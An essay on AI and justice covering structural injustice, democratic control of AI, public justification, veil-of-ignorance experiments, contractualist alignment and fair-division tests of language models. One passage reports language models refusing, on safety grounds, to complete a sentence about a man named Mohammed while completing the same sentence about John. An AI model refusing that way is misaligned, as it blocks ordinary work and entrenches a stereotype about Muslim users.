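Iris Marion Young's *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) defines injustice by what institutions prevent people from doing. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman 2024) describes her two main kinds of injustice, domination and oppression. Domination is "the institutional constraint on self-determination". People suffer domination when others can set the conditions of their actions and they have no such influence in return. Oppression is the institutional constraint on self-development, meaning people's ability to learn and use satisfying skills and to express their experience where others will listen.

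A person can be dominated without being oppressed. An engineer with no say in her company's policies is dominated, but she may still do skilled work and direct other people. A cleaner who takes orders from everyone and gives none is also powerless. Young counts powerlessness as one of five forms of oppression, along with exploitation, marginalisation, violence and cultural imperialism. Under cultural imperialism, a dominant group's outlook becomes the norm and everyone else is stereotyped. This covers much of what theorists of recognition object to, so on Young's account bad depictions are one part of a larger problem.

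Young called this injustice structural because she thought ordinary social processes cause most of it, often without any single wrongdoer. Kong illustrates the idea with a study of Uber drivers, taken from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. The study traced the gap between men's and women's earnings to experience, driving speed and location, and concluded that neither the algorithm nor the customers discriminated. But women may have less experience because harassment drives them off the platform, may drive more slowly because people judge fast women more harshly, and may avoid lucrative areas because they feel unsafe there. An audit of the pay formula would not detect these possible causes. What Uber should do would also depend on how much of the gap each factor explains.

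In *Justice and the politics of identity*, Ferguson (2026) reads Young as shifting from defining groups by identity to removing structural injustice, because groups are varied and changeable. This shift has a practical advantage over recognition, because women who drive for Uber can show that they face similar obstacles without agreeing on how to portray women or who speaks for them.

### Judging the institution together with its model

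Suppose a delivery company uses a program to assign shifts. The pay is good, the program makes equally few mistakes for every group of drivers, and its messages are polite. But managers change its rules without notice, and drivers who refuse a shift get fewer shifts afterwards. An auditor who checked only pay, error rates and messages would approve the program. A relational egalitarian would ask who can change the rules, whether they owe the drivers reasons, and what happens to drivers who refuse a shift.

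An individual right of appeal wouldn't give the drivers any influence over the rules. Anderson counts private domination as a loss of freedom even when people consent to it, so the company couldn't settle the matter by pointing out that the drivers signed a contract. The remedy could be to give drivers a vote on the rules, to stop penalising refusals, or to remove the program.

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, makes a similar shift from the model to its setting. What Green calls formal algorithmic fairness concerns only the inputs and outputs of one decision, while substantive algorithmic fairness also covers the social hierarchy that produced the inputs and the harm that follows from the outputs. Green suggests that governments reduce the disparities people bring to a decision and that institutions reduce what people lose when it goes against them. In college admissions,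 for example, that would mean narrowing racial gaps in schooling and creating more ways to live comfortably without a degree.

Green's main case is a program that helps American judges decide whom to detain before trial. Suppose the program predicts perfectly, the court detains everyone it labels high risk, and 300 of every 1,000 Black defendants would reoffend if released, compared with 150 of every 1,000 white defendants. Because the program makes no mistakes, it is calibrated and satisfies equalised odds. The court would still jail Black defendants at twice the rate of white defendants, and being jailed makes people more likely to be convicted and makes it harder for them to find work later. Green attributes the difference in risk to past and present discrimination, so the court would be punishing Black communities for conditions that others imposed on them.

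Suppose that better schools, housing and jobs reduce the first figure to 200, or that the court detains only one in five people labelled high risk and supervises or supports the rest.

| Reform | Black defendants detained, per 1,000 | White defendants detained, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 150 |
| Upstream | 200 | 150 |
| Downstream | 60 | 30 |
| Both | 40 | 30 |

The program is the same in every row. The downstream reform spares 240 of every 1,000 Black defendants from jail but leaves the ratio between the groups at two to one, so an auditor who tracked only that ratio would report no progress.

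Green presents these reforms as an escape from the impossibility of fairness, which slightly overstates what they do. The upstream reform moves towards equal base rates, an exception the theorem already allows, and the downstream reform makes the conflict matter less without resolving it. But Green is right that the theorem limits decisions about individuals and not the policies around them.

Harm to victims is the harder problem. With only the downstream reform, the court releases 240 Black and 120 white defendants who would have reoffended without supervision or support. Anderson includes freedom from violence among the things equals are entitled to, so relational equality gives reasons both for and against releasing them. Much depends on whether supervision and support prevent the crimes, and we can't learn that from a forecast of what people do without them.

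Green argues that even a perfect program wouldn't be enough, so improving an imperfect one may be the wrong project. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Zhang (2022) similarly argues that most statistical measures of fairness equalise some form of accuracy, which is hard to measure and wouldn't secure equal justice anyway. Green adds that adopting such a program makes detention look like the proper response to risk and hinders the search for alternatives. That effect is a good reason not to build the program where a court could realistically detain fewer people. But where the law will stay the same, judges without the program would still detain people based on their own guesses, so refusing to build it might help nobody.

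### Kong's framework across the stages of a system

Kong's framework for machine learning combines distributive equality, which covers lost money and opportunities, with relational equality, which covers representational harm. Kong keeps both because fixing one kind of harm can leave the other in place. Zhang relies on relational equality alone.

Some harms are of both kinds. Gay, lesbian and transgender video makers sued YouTube, alleging that its software marked harmless videos as adult content because they contained words like "lesbian". If the allegation is true, the makers lost advertising income and the platform treated their lives as unsuitable for general viewing. The table shows what Kong asks for at each stage and how it might apply to YouTube.

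| Stage | What Kong asks for | On YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Developers work out how the system could harm different people before they build it | Staff consider what happens when harmless videos contain words the software treats as adult |
| Collecting data | Affected communities help create and label the data, and shape the project | Queer communities help decide which videos count as safe |
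| Designing the product | Users can see the judgements and disagreements behind an output, and find other perspectives | The site explains how it flags videos and presents queer people's own accounts |
| After release | The company keeps collecting reports of harm and revising the system | Video makers report wrongful flags and staff change the system |

Kong also wants users to learn how such systems can favour dominant groups, without making users responsible for fixing them. A job applicant whose Igbo résumé is garbled when translated into German can lose work as well as recognition. Kong's model for data collection is Masakhane, a project in which more than 400 people from at least 20 countries built translation data for African languages. Companies can fake this kind of participation, so Kong asks them to involve several parts of a community and to respect people's choice not to take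 part.

Kong doubts that developers can fix depictions just by rebalancing or removing outputs. In one test, language models refused on safety grounds to complete a sentence about Mohammed getting into a plane, but completed the same sentence about John with a trip to Hawaii. The refusals removed a possible insult but left the association between Muslim names and danger in place.

The framework is more useful for addressing how AI systems depict people than for addressing who holds power over them. Kong places domination at the top of the framework but concentrates the practical advice on representational harm, because there is less technical work on it. People who label videos for YouTube influence what its software learns, but they remain as dominated as the delivery drivers if managers can still discard their labels or change the policy the next day.

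### Two arguments for democratic control

Wielinga and Buijsman propose giving affected people a share of that power. Many calls to democratise AI appeal to the results of doing so, such as safer or more useful products. If only results mattered, a company could dispense with democracy whenever its experts did better. They therefore look for reasons that hold even when participation doesn't improve the outcome.

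Research on how people judge procedures finds that they care about having a voice and about benevolence, meaning that decision-makers are willing to consider their needs and make this clear. In a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. People thought the algorithm fairer when they could try other divisions, discuss them and overrule it, even though 80 percent of the groups kept its division. Explaining its rules did not have this effect. Wielinga and Buijsman infer that institutions that develop and use AI need systematic ways to hear affected people and take them seriously.

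They acknowledge that the groups may simply have found the algorithm's division hard to improve. A few people discussing their own shares is also very different from the public governing a company's model. The experiment supports letting people influence decisions about themselves, but it is weak evidence for democratic control of how companies develop AI.

The other argument comes from Young, who called thorough democracy the opposite of domination. Search engines, social media feeds and fraud-detection systems shape what millions of people can do, but those people usually have no comparable influence over whoever runs the systems. In Dutch municipalities, for instance, civil servants often develop such systems at their own discretion, without a policy decision by elected politicians. Wielinga and Buijsman conclude that these systems dominate the people they affect unless those people share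 control. Oppressed groups in particular must be represented, and decision-makers must give their views due weight, which a simple majority vote may not achieve.

Johannes Himmelreich, a critic of democratising AI, objects that democracies already regulate it. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that legislation leaves many important choices open. A parliament that requires watermarks on AI-generated text hasn't decided whether companies may replace their translators with AI. This is true, but legislatures sometimes leave a choice open so that private people can make it. Wielinga and Buijsman also admit it is unclear how much influence amounts to domination. A supermarket's layout affects what people buy, but hardly anyone thinks customers should vote on it. Their argument works best for systems that people can't avoid, such as those of a benefits agency.

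### When participation exploits people

Participation can itself be exploitative. The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus warns that institutions may use marginalised people's knowledge mainly to benefit themselves. A university, for example, may expect its Black staff to do extra work on diversity that helps the university more than it helps them. Pohlhaus says that expecting excluded people to fill the gaps in an institution's knowledge is like expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will have ramps. An institution may also invite testimony and then demand a standard of proof that nobody could meet. Himmelreich adds that the most marginalised people have the least time and money for meetings.

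Wielinga and Buijsman answer that institutions can pay participants, let them choose which issues to discuss, and record their views so that others can check what happened to those views. Some people on unemployment benefits are too ill to take part, so officials should learn about their needs in other ways. Their most interesting suggestion is to concentrate on governance, which gives people more control for less work, and to involve people in design only where governance requires it. Governance includes deciding whether and how an agency may use a system.

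Payment solves only part of the problem, because managers can still waste a paid panel's time by ignoring it. The emphasis on governance is more convincing, but governance and design are hard to separate. If a patients' council had approved the hospital model without examining its use of past spending to measure need, it would have missed the most important decision. Such a council would need its own technical advisers and the power to reject a model.

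### Measuring domination

Nobody can detect domination from a model's outputs alone, because unused power does not affect them. Suppose two agencies made identical eligibility decisions last year. Managers at the first can change the eligibility model overnight, while managers at the second need the consent of an elected claimants' council. Only the first agency's claimants are subject to the managers' unchecked power.

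An auditor would learn more from contracts, rules and voting rights. She could find out who can change the system or switch it off, who has to give reasons, what people lose by leaving, and how often managers act on participants' recommendations. Even these facts can mislead, since managers will accept every recommendation from a panel that proposes only what they already want. Kong identifies representational harm using categories rather than a precise metric, and treats one clear instance of stereotyping or erasure as enough to establish it. A similar checklist could identify domination, but the auditor would have to judge for herself which of two dominating systems is worse.

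### Power as a good to distribute

A defender of distributive justice could add power to the list of goods to be distributed. Rawls's primary goods already include the powers that go with positions of authority, and votes are easy to count and distribute equally. Kong replies with Young's objection that nobody can distribute a relationship. This objection is persuasive for esteem but less so for control, because Young's own definition of domination depends on whether influence runs both ways, which is close to asking how evenly people share power.

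Equal shares wouldn't always be enough, though. If two neighbours could each have the other evicted without giving a reason, they would have equal power, but each would live at the other's mercy. Unlike a rule of equal shares, Anderson's account explains why this is bad. A distributive theory could forbid such powers, but it would then be judging relationships as well as shares. Such a theory could include most of what relational egalitarians want, provided it didn't let an agency offset its power over people by paying them. Anderson holds that private satisfactions can't make up for public oppression, so the delivery company couldn't justify its control over drivers by raising their pay.

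### Who has to act

Developers mostly can't carry out Green's upstream reforms, since no software company can desegregate schools or end the causes of crime. If an injustice has many causes, each organisation can also blame the others. Kong accepts that developers can't remove structural inequality alone, but says they must not wait for society to change first.

It is sensible to divide responsibility according to what each organisation controls. Legislatures can fund schools and limit detention. A court can decide what happens to someone with a high score, and a benefits agency can give claimants a say before it buys a model. A developer can disclose what its model predicts, design it so that the agency can switch it off, and refuse to sell it for some uses. Refusal has limited effect if a competitor will sell a similar model, so it is a poor substitute for a law that applies to all developers.

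## Choosing principles when people disagree about justice

A law for all AI developers would have to specify what justice requires of them, but the people it binds disagree about that. A libertarian, a utilitarian and a follower of Rawls could agree on every fact about a lending model, hear each other's arguments, and still disagree about whether a bank should be allowed to use it. Lawmakers therefore need a way to choose principles that people could accept even if they would have preferred different ones.

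Public justification means giving reasons for a rule that people with different moral outlooks could accept. Binns proposed it as a standard for automated decisions. On this view, a bank or agency has to justify its model by shared principles, not by controversial claims that citizens might reasonably reject. For example, an agency couldn't defend a benefits model by quoting scripture, though it is less clear whether it could do so by appealing to Rawls's theory of justice.

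### Do accusations of bias presuppose egalitarianism?

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, which appeared in the journal Bioethics in 2025, uses this standard against egalitarians. The argument has five steps.

1. When regulators or campaigners call an algorithm biased, they are demanding that somebody fix it, restrict it or compensate its victims.
2. People who use power or pressure may make such a demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. Otherwise they are imposing their will.
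3. The usual accounts of bias assume that inequality is wrong in itself, and that any action that adds to an unjust situation is also wrong.
4. Reasonable people reject both assumptions.
5. Regulators and campaigners therefore shouldn't rely on these accounts.

The main example is a program that detects a diabetic eye disease. Trained graders catch 90 percent of the patients who need a specialist. The program catches 97 percent of these patients in ethnic group M and 100 percent in the rest of the population. A strict egalitarian would forbid it. A moderate egalitarian might use it but would want the developer to keep reducing the gap. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off could welcome it, because group M gets better care than before. By a sufficiency standard, 97 percent is probably enough, and a libertarian would find no force or fraud to object to. The paper concludes that a regulator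 shouldn't call the program biased.

If the program caught only 89 percent of the patients in group M, all these theories would object to using it on them, because it would be worse than the care doctors already provide. Even a libertarian could call using it that way deception, because patients expect at least the usual standard of care.

A second version of the case tests the assumption about adding to injustice. Members of group M are at least 20 percent of diabetics but only 7.3 percent of the patients whom graders refer. Discrimination has pushed many of them into insecure work, and they can't take time off for screening. For every 1,000 patients referred now, the program would raise referrals from group M from 73 to about 79 and referrals of other patients from 927 to 1,030, so group M's share would fall to 7.1 percent. More people in group M would get treatment, but the disparity would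 grow. The paper argues that a reasonable person could deny that a clinic does wrong by using the program, since a diagnostic tool isn't the right remedy for discrimination at work.

By the paper's definition, a program is biased against a group only if it is less accurate for that group, its use is unjust by the most permissive of the reasonable theories of justice, and nobody could reasonably deny that the injustice comes from its users shirking their responsibilities. Even if the reasonable theories include libertarianism, which might seem to excuse nearly everything, the paper argues that a lending model would still be biased if it rejected a Black applicant and accepted a white one with the same risk profile. A libertarian may oppose a law against this, but it would be unreasonable to see nothing wrong with it.

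The paper seems right that many definitions of bias take a side in the argument about justice. Its conclusion is less convincing because it restricts critics much more than the organisations they criticise. A hospital that adopts the eye program also exercises power over the patients in group M, some of whom could reasonably reject the hospital's reasons. If critics need everyone's agreement and hospitals don't, the hospitals will win most disputes. Gabriel puts the burden on whoever deploys the system, which seems fairer.

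A lot also depends on who counts as reasonable. The paper requires reasonable people to have flawless reasoning, equally good evidence and adequate moral motivation. It excludes some libertarians because they lack a good account of why discrimination would be permissible. An egalitarian could try to exclude the remaining libertarians in the same way. The paper accepts that its definition of bias would become more egalitarian if that worked.

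### Three routes to fair principles

Gabriel argued in 2020 that this kind of disagreement is the central problem in deciding what values AI should have. Even someone who had found the true moral theory couldn't convince everyone else with evidence and reasoning, so building it into powerful systems would mean imposing it on them. He therefore considered three possible ways to choose principles fairly.

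One approach is to look for an **overlapping consensus**, where people endorse the same principle for different reasons. Human rights are the most promising candidate. Some people support them because they think life is sacred and others because they think rights promote welfare, and there are arguments for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, such as violence against people, so an agency couldn't use them to decide which of 4,000 applicants to house. A right to housing or healthcare would give more guidance, but fewer people accept such rights.

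Codes of AI ethics show how shallow a consensus can be. Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 of them in 2019 and found that they converged on five principles, including justice and fairness. But Gabriel points out that people who endorse "justice" may disagree about whether it concerns only how systems decide or also who gains from them, which is again the dispute between procedural and distributive justice. Companies wrote the largest share of the codes, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

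Another route is Rawls's veil of ignorance. In Gabriel's version, people choose principles for AI without knowing their position in society or their own moral beliefs. He expected them to want safe systems, to forbid actions that benefit nobody, and probably to keep some human control. More tentatively, he thought they might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. He also expected the principles to vary with the kind of AI, since a personal assistant and a welfare system do different things.

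The remaining option is **social choice**, which combines people's actual views using a fair procedure. This is harder than it sounds. Suppose three citizens rank three rules for a benefits model.

| Citizen | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Greatest total | Sufficiency | Maximin |
| Ravi | Sufficiency | Maximin | Greatest total |
| Cleo | Maximin | Greatest total | Sufficiency |

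Ana and Cleo prefer the greatest total to sufficiency, Ana and Ravi prefer sufficiency to maximin, and Ravi and Cleo prefer maximin to the greatest total. Each rule therefore loses to another by two votes to one, and whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one avoids every problem of this sort.

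Gabriel nonetheless saw a strong case for voting and public debate, because they lead to principles that people have actually endorsed. Existing law is one product of such a process. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes steering AI systems by law because the public can at least comment on proposed rules, write to legislators and sit on juries. It argues that current alignment methods, with few exceptions, give the public no meaningful part, and that many of the leading reward models, which score a system's answers during training, are secret. Law is a sensible starting point for a benefits agency, which has to follow it anyway. It is a weaker guide for a chatbot, because the law allows many different answers to most of what people ask. Laws can also be unjust, as when legislatures enacted racial segregation.

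### Is the goal of alignment an open question?

Gabriel's 2020 search for a fair process looks inconsistent with his 2022 claim that the goal of alignment in major institutions "is not an open question".

The two positions are compatible if we read the later claim narrowly. In the same essay, Gabriel goes on to ask whether engineers may align other systems "with their own preferred values". He may mean only that a benefits agency and its vendor lack this freedom because principles of justice already apply to them. That would leave open which principles apply. The earlier work also covers AI of every kind, while the later claim concerns the basic structure.

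Gabriel's two treatments of the difference principle are harder to reconcile. In 2022 he applied it to AI systems as a requirement of justice. In 2020 he suggested it only as a principle that people behind a veil of ignorance might choose, and the veil was one of three methods he considered for choosing principles. A society that voted on the matter might well prefer a guaranteed minimum, and if fair votes have authority, the goal is open until people have voted. Gabriel could answer that publicity and the basic liberties are fixed in advance, because no vote is fair without free speech and reasons that citizens can examine. He could then offer the difference principle as a proposal for citizens to debate. This position is less confident than the 2022 essay but keeps most of its practical demands.

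### What people choose behind a veil

Rawls expected people behind the veil to choose maximin. Harsanyi expected them to choose whatever gives the highest overall return.

Suppose four fields would yield 10, 20, 40 and 60 trees, and an AI assistant could add either 10 trees to each of the two poorest fields or 20 to each of the two richest. The first option gives 20, 30, 40 and 60 trees, an average of 37.5, and the second gives 10, 20, 60 and 80, an average of 42.5. Someone with an equal chance of getting each field would therefore expect more trees under the second option. Harsanyi's reasoning supports that option unless the first few trees are worth much more to people than later ones.

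Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), including Gabriel, tested the predictions with a game of this kind in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. They ran five online studies with a total of 2,508 participants. Each participant was one of four players, whose fields differed in richness, and earned a bonus that rose with their own harvest. Participants chose one of two principles for an AI assistant: help the players who were most disadvantaged at the start, or collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the richer fields. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and the controls chose afterwards.

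The table gives odds ratios for choosing to help the worst-off. A ratio of 1 means the veil made no difference. If half of the control group chose to help the worst-off, a ratio of 2.6 would mean about 72 percent of the people behind the veil did.

| Study | People recruited | Change from the first study | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | More participants | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
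| 3 | 891 | Participants harvested trees in a real-time game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

The two large studies give the best estimates, which are much lower than the first study's. Still, most people behind the veil of ignorance chose to help the worst-off, as Rawls would have expected. Caution about money seems unlikely to explain this choice, because the largest harvest bonus was £1.50.

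Weidinger and colleagues then gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In study 2, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and whose choice would now cost them money, 66 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept it, compared with 30 percent of the controls. Habit alone doesn't explain this difference, because among people who had chosen the largest harvest, only 29 percent of those behind the veil and 33 percent of the controls kept that choice when it no longer suited them.

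Part of the gap between 66 and 30 percent probably comes from who was in each group. A control participant with a poor field could choose to help the worst-off out of self-interest, and would naturally switch when given a rich field. People behind the veil had no such motive. The extra round was also hypothetical, so nobody lost anything by keeping their first choice.

### Fairness, labels and the limits of the game

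Weidinger and colleagues also asked participants why they made their choices. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness or equality explained 51.2 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil. Attitudes to risk explained 6.5 percent, and political views explained 2.5 percent or less. The researchers conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness.

The gap is large, but the comparison is biased towards fairness as the explanation. People gave their reasons after choosing, and anyone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged is likely to describe that as fair. The risk questions measured a general attitude, which is bound to predict a single choice less well than an explanation of that choice does. Study 4 is also hard to explain by fairness, because people behind the veil still favoured the worst-off when the others were bots, which can't be treated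 unfairly in any ordinary sense. Some participants may have been protecting themselves against a poor field, and some may have been following a rule they use with people.

The labels matter more, because "most disadvantaged" has a moral weight that "as many trees as possible" lacks. Weidinger and colleagues replaced both with letters and found that the veil no longer had a significant effect on choices, although people behind it still mentioned fairness more often than the controls did. They infer that people need words to reason morally about a principle. Wording alone can't explain the original difference, because both groups saw the same labels, but the first label may have had more influence on people behind the veil, who didn't know their interests and so had no selfish reason to choose either way. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the second principle a moral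 label too, such as "do the most good for the group".

Participants had only two options, and people who think everyone should have enough, who give the worse-off extra weight or who accept maximin would all have picked the same one. We therefore can't tell from these studies which of those rules people want. In earlier experiments, Frohlich and colleagues found support for a mixed principle that guarantees a minimum and then maximises the total. Huang, Greene and Bazerman reported in 2019 that veil-of-ignorance reasoning "favors the greater good", which is closer to Harsanyi's view. The principle people choose may depend on what they are dividing and which options the researchers offer.

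The participants were all British residents who were fluent in English and had completed at least 200 earlier online studies. The researchers excluded about 400 people who failed a comprehension test, leaving 2,101. This sample is reasonable for testing whether a veil changes choices but poor for finding out what the people affected by a benefits model would choose, since it would include few claimants who struggle with online forms.

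Even a perfect sample wouldn't show that the chosen principle is justified. Most participants behind the veil chose it, but they didn't all agree, and a minority wanted the largest harvest. The experiment also hid less than Gabriel's thought experiment does. Participants didn't know their field, but they knew their own moral beliefs, so a libertarian might still have asked who owned the assistant before deciding whom it should help. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of evidence can't settle a moral question, and they list ownership among the things to test next. The studies do support a modest use of the veil. If a city asked residents to choose a rule for its housing model before they knew whether they would need housing, their answers would probably be less selfish and more stable.

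### Against intentions and "helpful, honest, harmless"

Developers often describe the goal of alignment without mentioning justice. Some say a system should do what its user intends, and others say it should be helpful, honest and harmless. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) argues that both goals are incomplete and that their supporters justify them in the wrong way.

Principles such as following intentions, being helpful and being honest are incomplete because many systems affect several people at once. Suppose a benefits agency uses a chatbot to answer claimants. The agency intends it to keep calls short, but a claimant wants to know about every payment she could receive. An instruction to follow intentions leaves open whose to follow, and an instruction to be helpful leaves open whether to help the agency save money or help her claim it. The chatbot could be honest while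 doing either. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) similarly argues that honesty is important but can't by itself make a system aligned, because other values, such as kindness, sometimes outweigh it.

The objection about justification is that neither goal properly accounts for what a developer owes to the people its system affects. These people hold different beliefs about value and are entitled to reasons they could accept. Gabriel and Keeling propose that AI should follow principles that come from a fair process and may differ between contexts.

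A defender of "helpful, honest, harmless" could fairly say that it was only a rough guide for training, and that denying someone a benefit she is due counts as harm. But to apply this idea of harm, the developer needs a theory of justice to determine what she is due, and the phrase doesn't supply one.

A fair process also has to decide how much weight each person's claim gets. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* builds on Gabriel's 2020 work and argues, following Broome, that people should count in proportion to the strength of their claims. For the chatbot, this might give claimants more weight than taxpayers who object to the cost. But people who disagree about justice also disagree about whose claims are strong, and a libertarian would put the taxpayers first.

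### Cheap approximations of agreement

Contractualism is the view that we should act on terms that the people affected would agree to. A chatbot can't hold a public consultation before each answer, so Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), including Gabriel, propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems should estimate these terms, and spend more effort on the estimate when a case is unusual or the stakes are high.

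They give one mathematical version of the ideal. Let Δuᵢ(x) be what person i gains from an arrangement x, compared with no agreement at all. The best arrangement has the largest product

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x).

The Nash bargaining solution is the arrangement that maximises the product of everyone's gains. If one arrangement gives two people gains of 9 and 1 and another gives them 4 and 4, the products are 9 and 16, so the solution is the second arrangement, even though its total is lower. But working out everyone's gains takes time and computing power, so the system instead picks the decision method with the highest expected product minus a penalty for the time and computing power it uses.

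Following a rule that earlier agreements have produced, such as "don't open other people's files", takes the least effort. Simulating a negotiation among the people affected takes more, and bringing real people together, as a citizens' assembly does, takes the most. Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If every neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, enforcing the ban serves nobody, and a system that treated the rule as a summary of what people would accept could infer that.

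They tested the idea on language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent must decide whether to open a protected file when its owner can't be reached. Following the rule gave the right answer in the easy cases, but in the hard cases breaking it would benefit everybody, including the person the rule protects. Models told to follow rules used little computing but often failed the hard cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but used the most computing. Models told to choose between the two methods fell in between on both accuracy and computing.

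These results show that a short instruction can change how much effort a model puts into a moral decision. They are much weaker evidence on whether simulated bargaining finds what people would agree to. Levine and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves by asking what a simulated bargain would produce, which gave an advantage to models that did the same. The hard cases also leave out the problem this section addresses, because everyone gains from the right answer, whereas someone has to lose in a dispute over who gets the last 1,000 housing payments.

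Another weakness of the formula as a theory of justice is that it measures gains from wherever people start. Suppose a rich household and a poor one could save a total of 100 a month by sharing a service. If we measure gains in money, the product is largest when each saves 50, however unequal their incomes. A tax on the rich to support the poor isn't a mutual gain, so the formula gives the rich no reason to agree to it. Rawls used the veil to stop people from bargaining with advantages like these. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest modifying the approach to centre on impartial deliberation, which would help if it means ignoring what each party would have without an agreement.

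Simulated negotiators may also be poor substitutes for real ones. Wang and colleagues found that language models simulating survey participants gave less varied answers than real members of the same group. A model that relies on stereotypes to simulate claimants could reach an agreement that few real claimants would accept.

Levine and colleagues' approach seems most useful for everyday conflicts, where a sensible rule usually works but an exception would help everyone. Asking people, which is also on their list of methods, is a better way to choose the rule for dividing scarce benefits.

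### Whose agreement counts?

Before people can choose principles behind a veil of ignorance or by vote, someone has to decide who is included. The worst-off person the principles protect will be far poorer if everyone in the world chooses than if only the people of one country do. Gabriel noted in 2020 that a strict global version of the difference principle would require AI to benefit the world's worst-off people before anyone could call it aligned. A health chatbot sold only in Britain could satisfy a British version of the principle while doing nothing for a patient in Malawi.

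Gabriel considers letting each society use its own principles and gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A society may widely support practices that oppress some of its members, and governing a territory doesn't give anyone the right to use AI against those members. Societies with decent but different principles may still come into conflict. And a system that works across borders may be hard to divide into national versions.

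The first reason is the strongest, and it also counts against treating public justification as agreement within one society, since citizens can agree on a principle just because they share a prejudice. As for the third reason, developers could presumably give a chatbot different instructions in different countries, though much of its behavior would come from training shared across all of them.

Weidinger and colleagues report that people's choices were fairly stable across cultures in earlier veil-of-ignorance experiments, which covered countries including India, South Korea and Poland. Those experiments were about society's wealth, not AI, and Weidinger and colleagues call for cross-cultural research on AI principles.

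In the meantime, it seems sensible to answer the question separately for each type of system. A benefits model applies one country's law to people who live there, so that country's public should choose the distributive rule, within limits set by human rights. An assistant used worldwide has no single public. Its developer has a better case for building in thin principles that nearly everyone accepts, such as not helping anyone commit violence, than for building in one country's views on taxation. This approach still leaves the developer much discretion, and it doesn't settle what the rich countries that build most AI owe to everyone else.

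### What an average rater leaves out

Developers already combine many people's judgements when they train models on ratings. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question about inheritance tax, and 60 prefer the first. A common method gives each answer a single score based on how often raters prefer it, then trains the model to produce answers with high scores. If training optimises strongly enough for that score, the model will give the first answer nearly every time, even though 40 of the raters preferred the second.

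An average also hides how unevenly people feel. If half the raters give an answer 10 out of 10 and the other half find it insulting and give it 0, its average is 5, the same as for an answer that everyone finds tolerable and scores 5. Averaging in effect applies the greatest-total rule to approval, so it is open to Rawls's objection that one person's pleasure doesn't make up for another's loss.

A developer could keep each group's ratings separate and choose the answer whose lowest group rating is highest. This would favour answers that every group can tolerate, but it would also give great influence to any group that is hard to please, including people who dislike every answer that treats immigrants as equals. Neuman argues that human preferences are evidence about what a model should do rather than the final standard. Someone must still distinguish "legitimate pluralism from preventable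 harm", and Neuman warns that alignment may otherwise produce a consensus of its own.

In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), the research group MINT summarizes work by two of its members, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, on crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and constitutional AI, in which a developer trains a model to follow written principles. Schuster and Kilov argue that when people reasonably disagree about a moral question, none of these methods gives enough reason to think the model's answer is correct or makes that answer politically legitimate.

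A chatbot often doesn't need to choose between principles of justice, because it can describe a disagreement without resolving it. If a user asks whether inheritance tax is just, it can explain what a libertarian and an egalitarian would each say and let the user decide. But an agency that uses the same model to rank claimants can't leave the question open. It needs a rule that someone with public authority has chosen and can defend to the claimants it ranks lowest.

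## How language models divide goods

If an agency asks a language model to split a budget "fairly" without specifying a rule, it gets an answer that favours some people over others. The rule behind the answer comes from the model's training and the wording of the request, so it may be one that nobody at the agency chose. Researchers have tried to identify that rule by giving models small division problems, and have often given people the same problems.

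### Three goods and two people

Most of these problems come from the mathematics of fair division, which adds some standards to maximin and the greatest total.

- A division is equitable if everyone's share is worth the same to them, by their own valuation.
- It is envy-free if nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own.
- It is Pareto optimal if nobody could get more without someone else getting less.

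In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) give an example where these standards conflict. Ida values a desk at 45, a bicycle at 20 and a lamp at 35, while Joel values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Ida gets | Joel gets | Worth to Ida | Worth to Joel | Standard met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Desk | 35 | 35 | Equitable |
| Desk | Bicycle | 45 | 40 | Envy-free |
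| Desk | Bicycle and lamp | 45 | 65 | Maximin, Pareto optimal |
| Desk and lamp | Bicycle | 80 | 40 | Greatest total, Pareto optimal |

The equitable division throws away the bicycle, which Joel wants most, and both he and Ida would do better under either of the last two. This is another example of Parfit's levelling down. Avoiding envy also requires throwing something away. Each of them values the three goods at 100 in total, so if all three are handed out, each needs a share worth at least 50 to be free of envy, and no division gives both of them that much. Under maximin, for example, Ida would rather have Joel's bicycle and lamp, which are worth 55 to her.

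### The models of 2024

Hosseini and Khanna tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B on ten problems from a 2007 experiment with people. They asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem. All four models date from 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The models rarely chose equal outcomes unless the division was also envy-free. In one problem, 33 percent of people chose the exactly equal division. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did.

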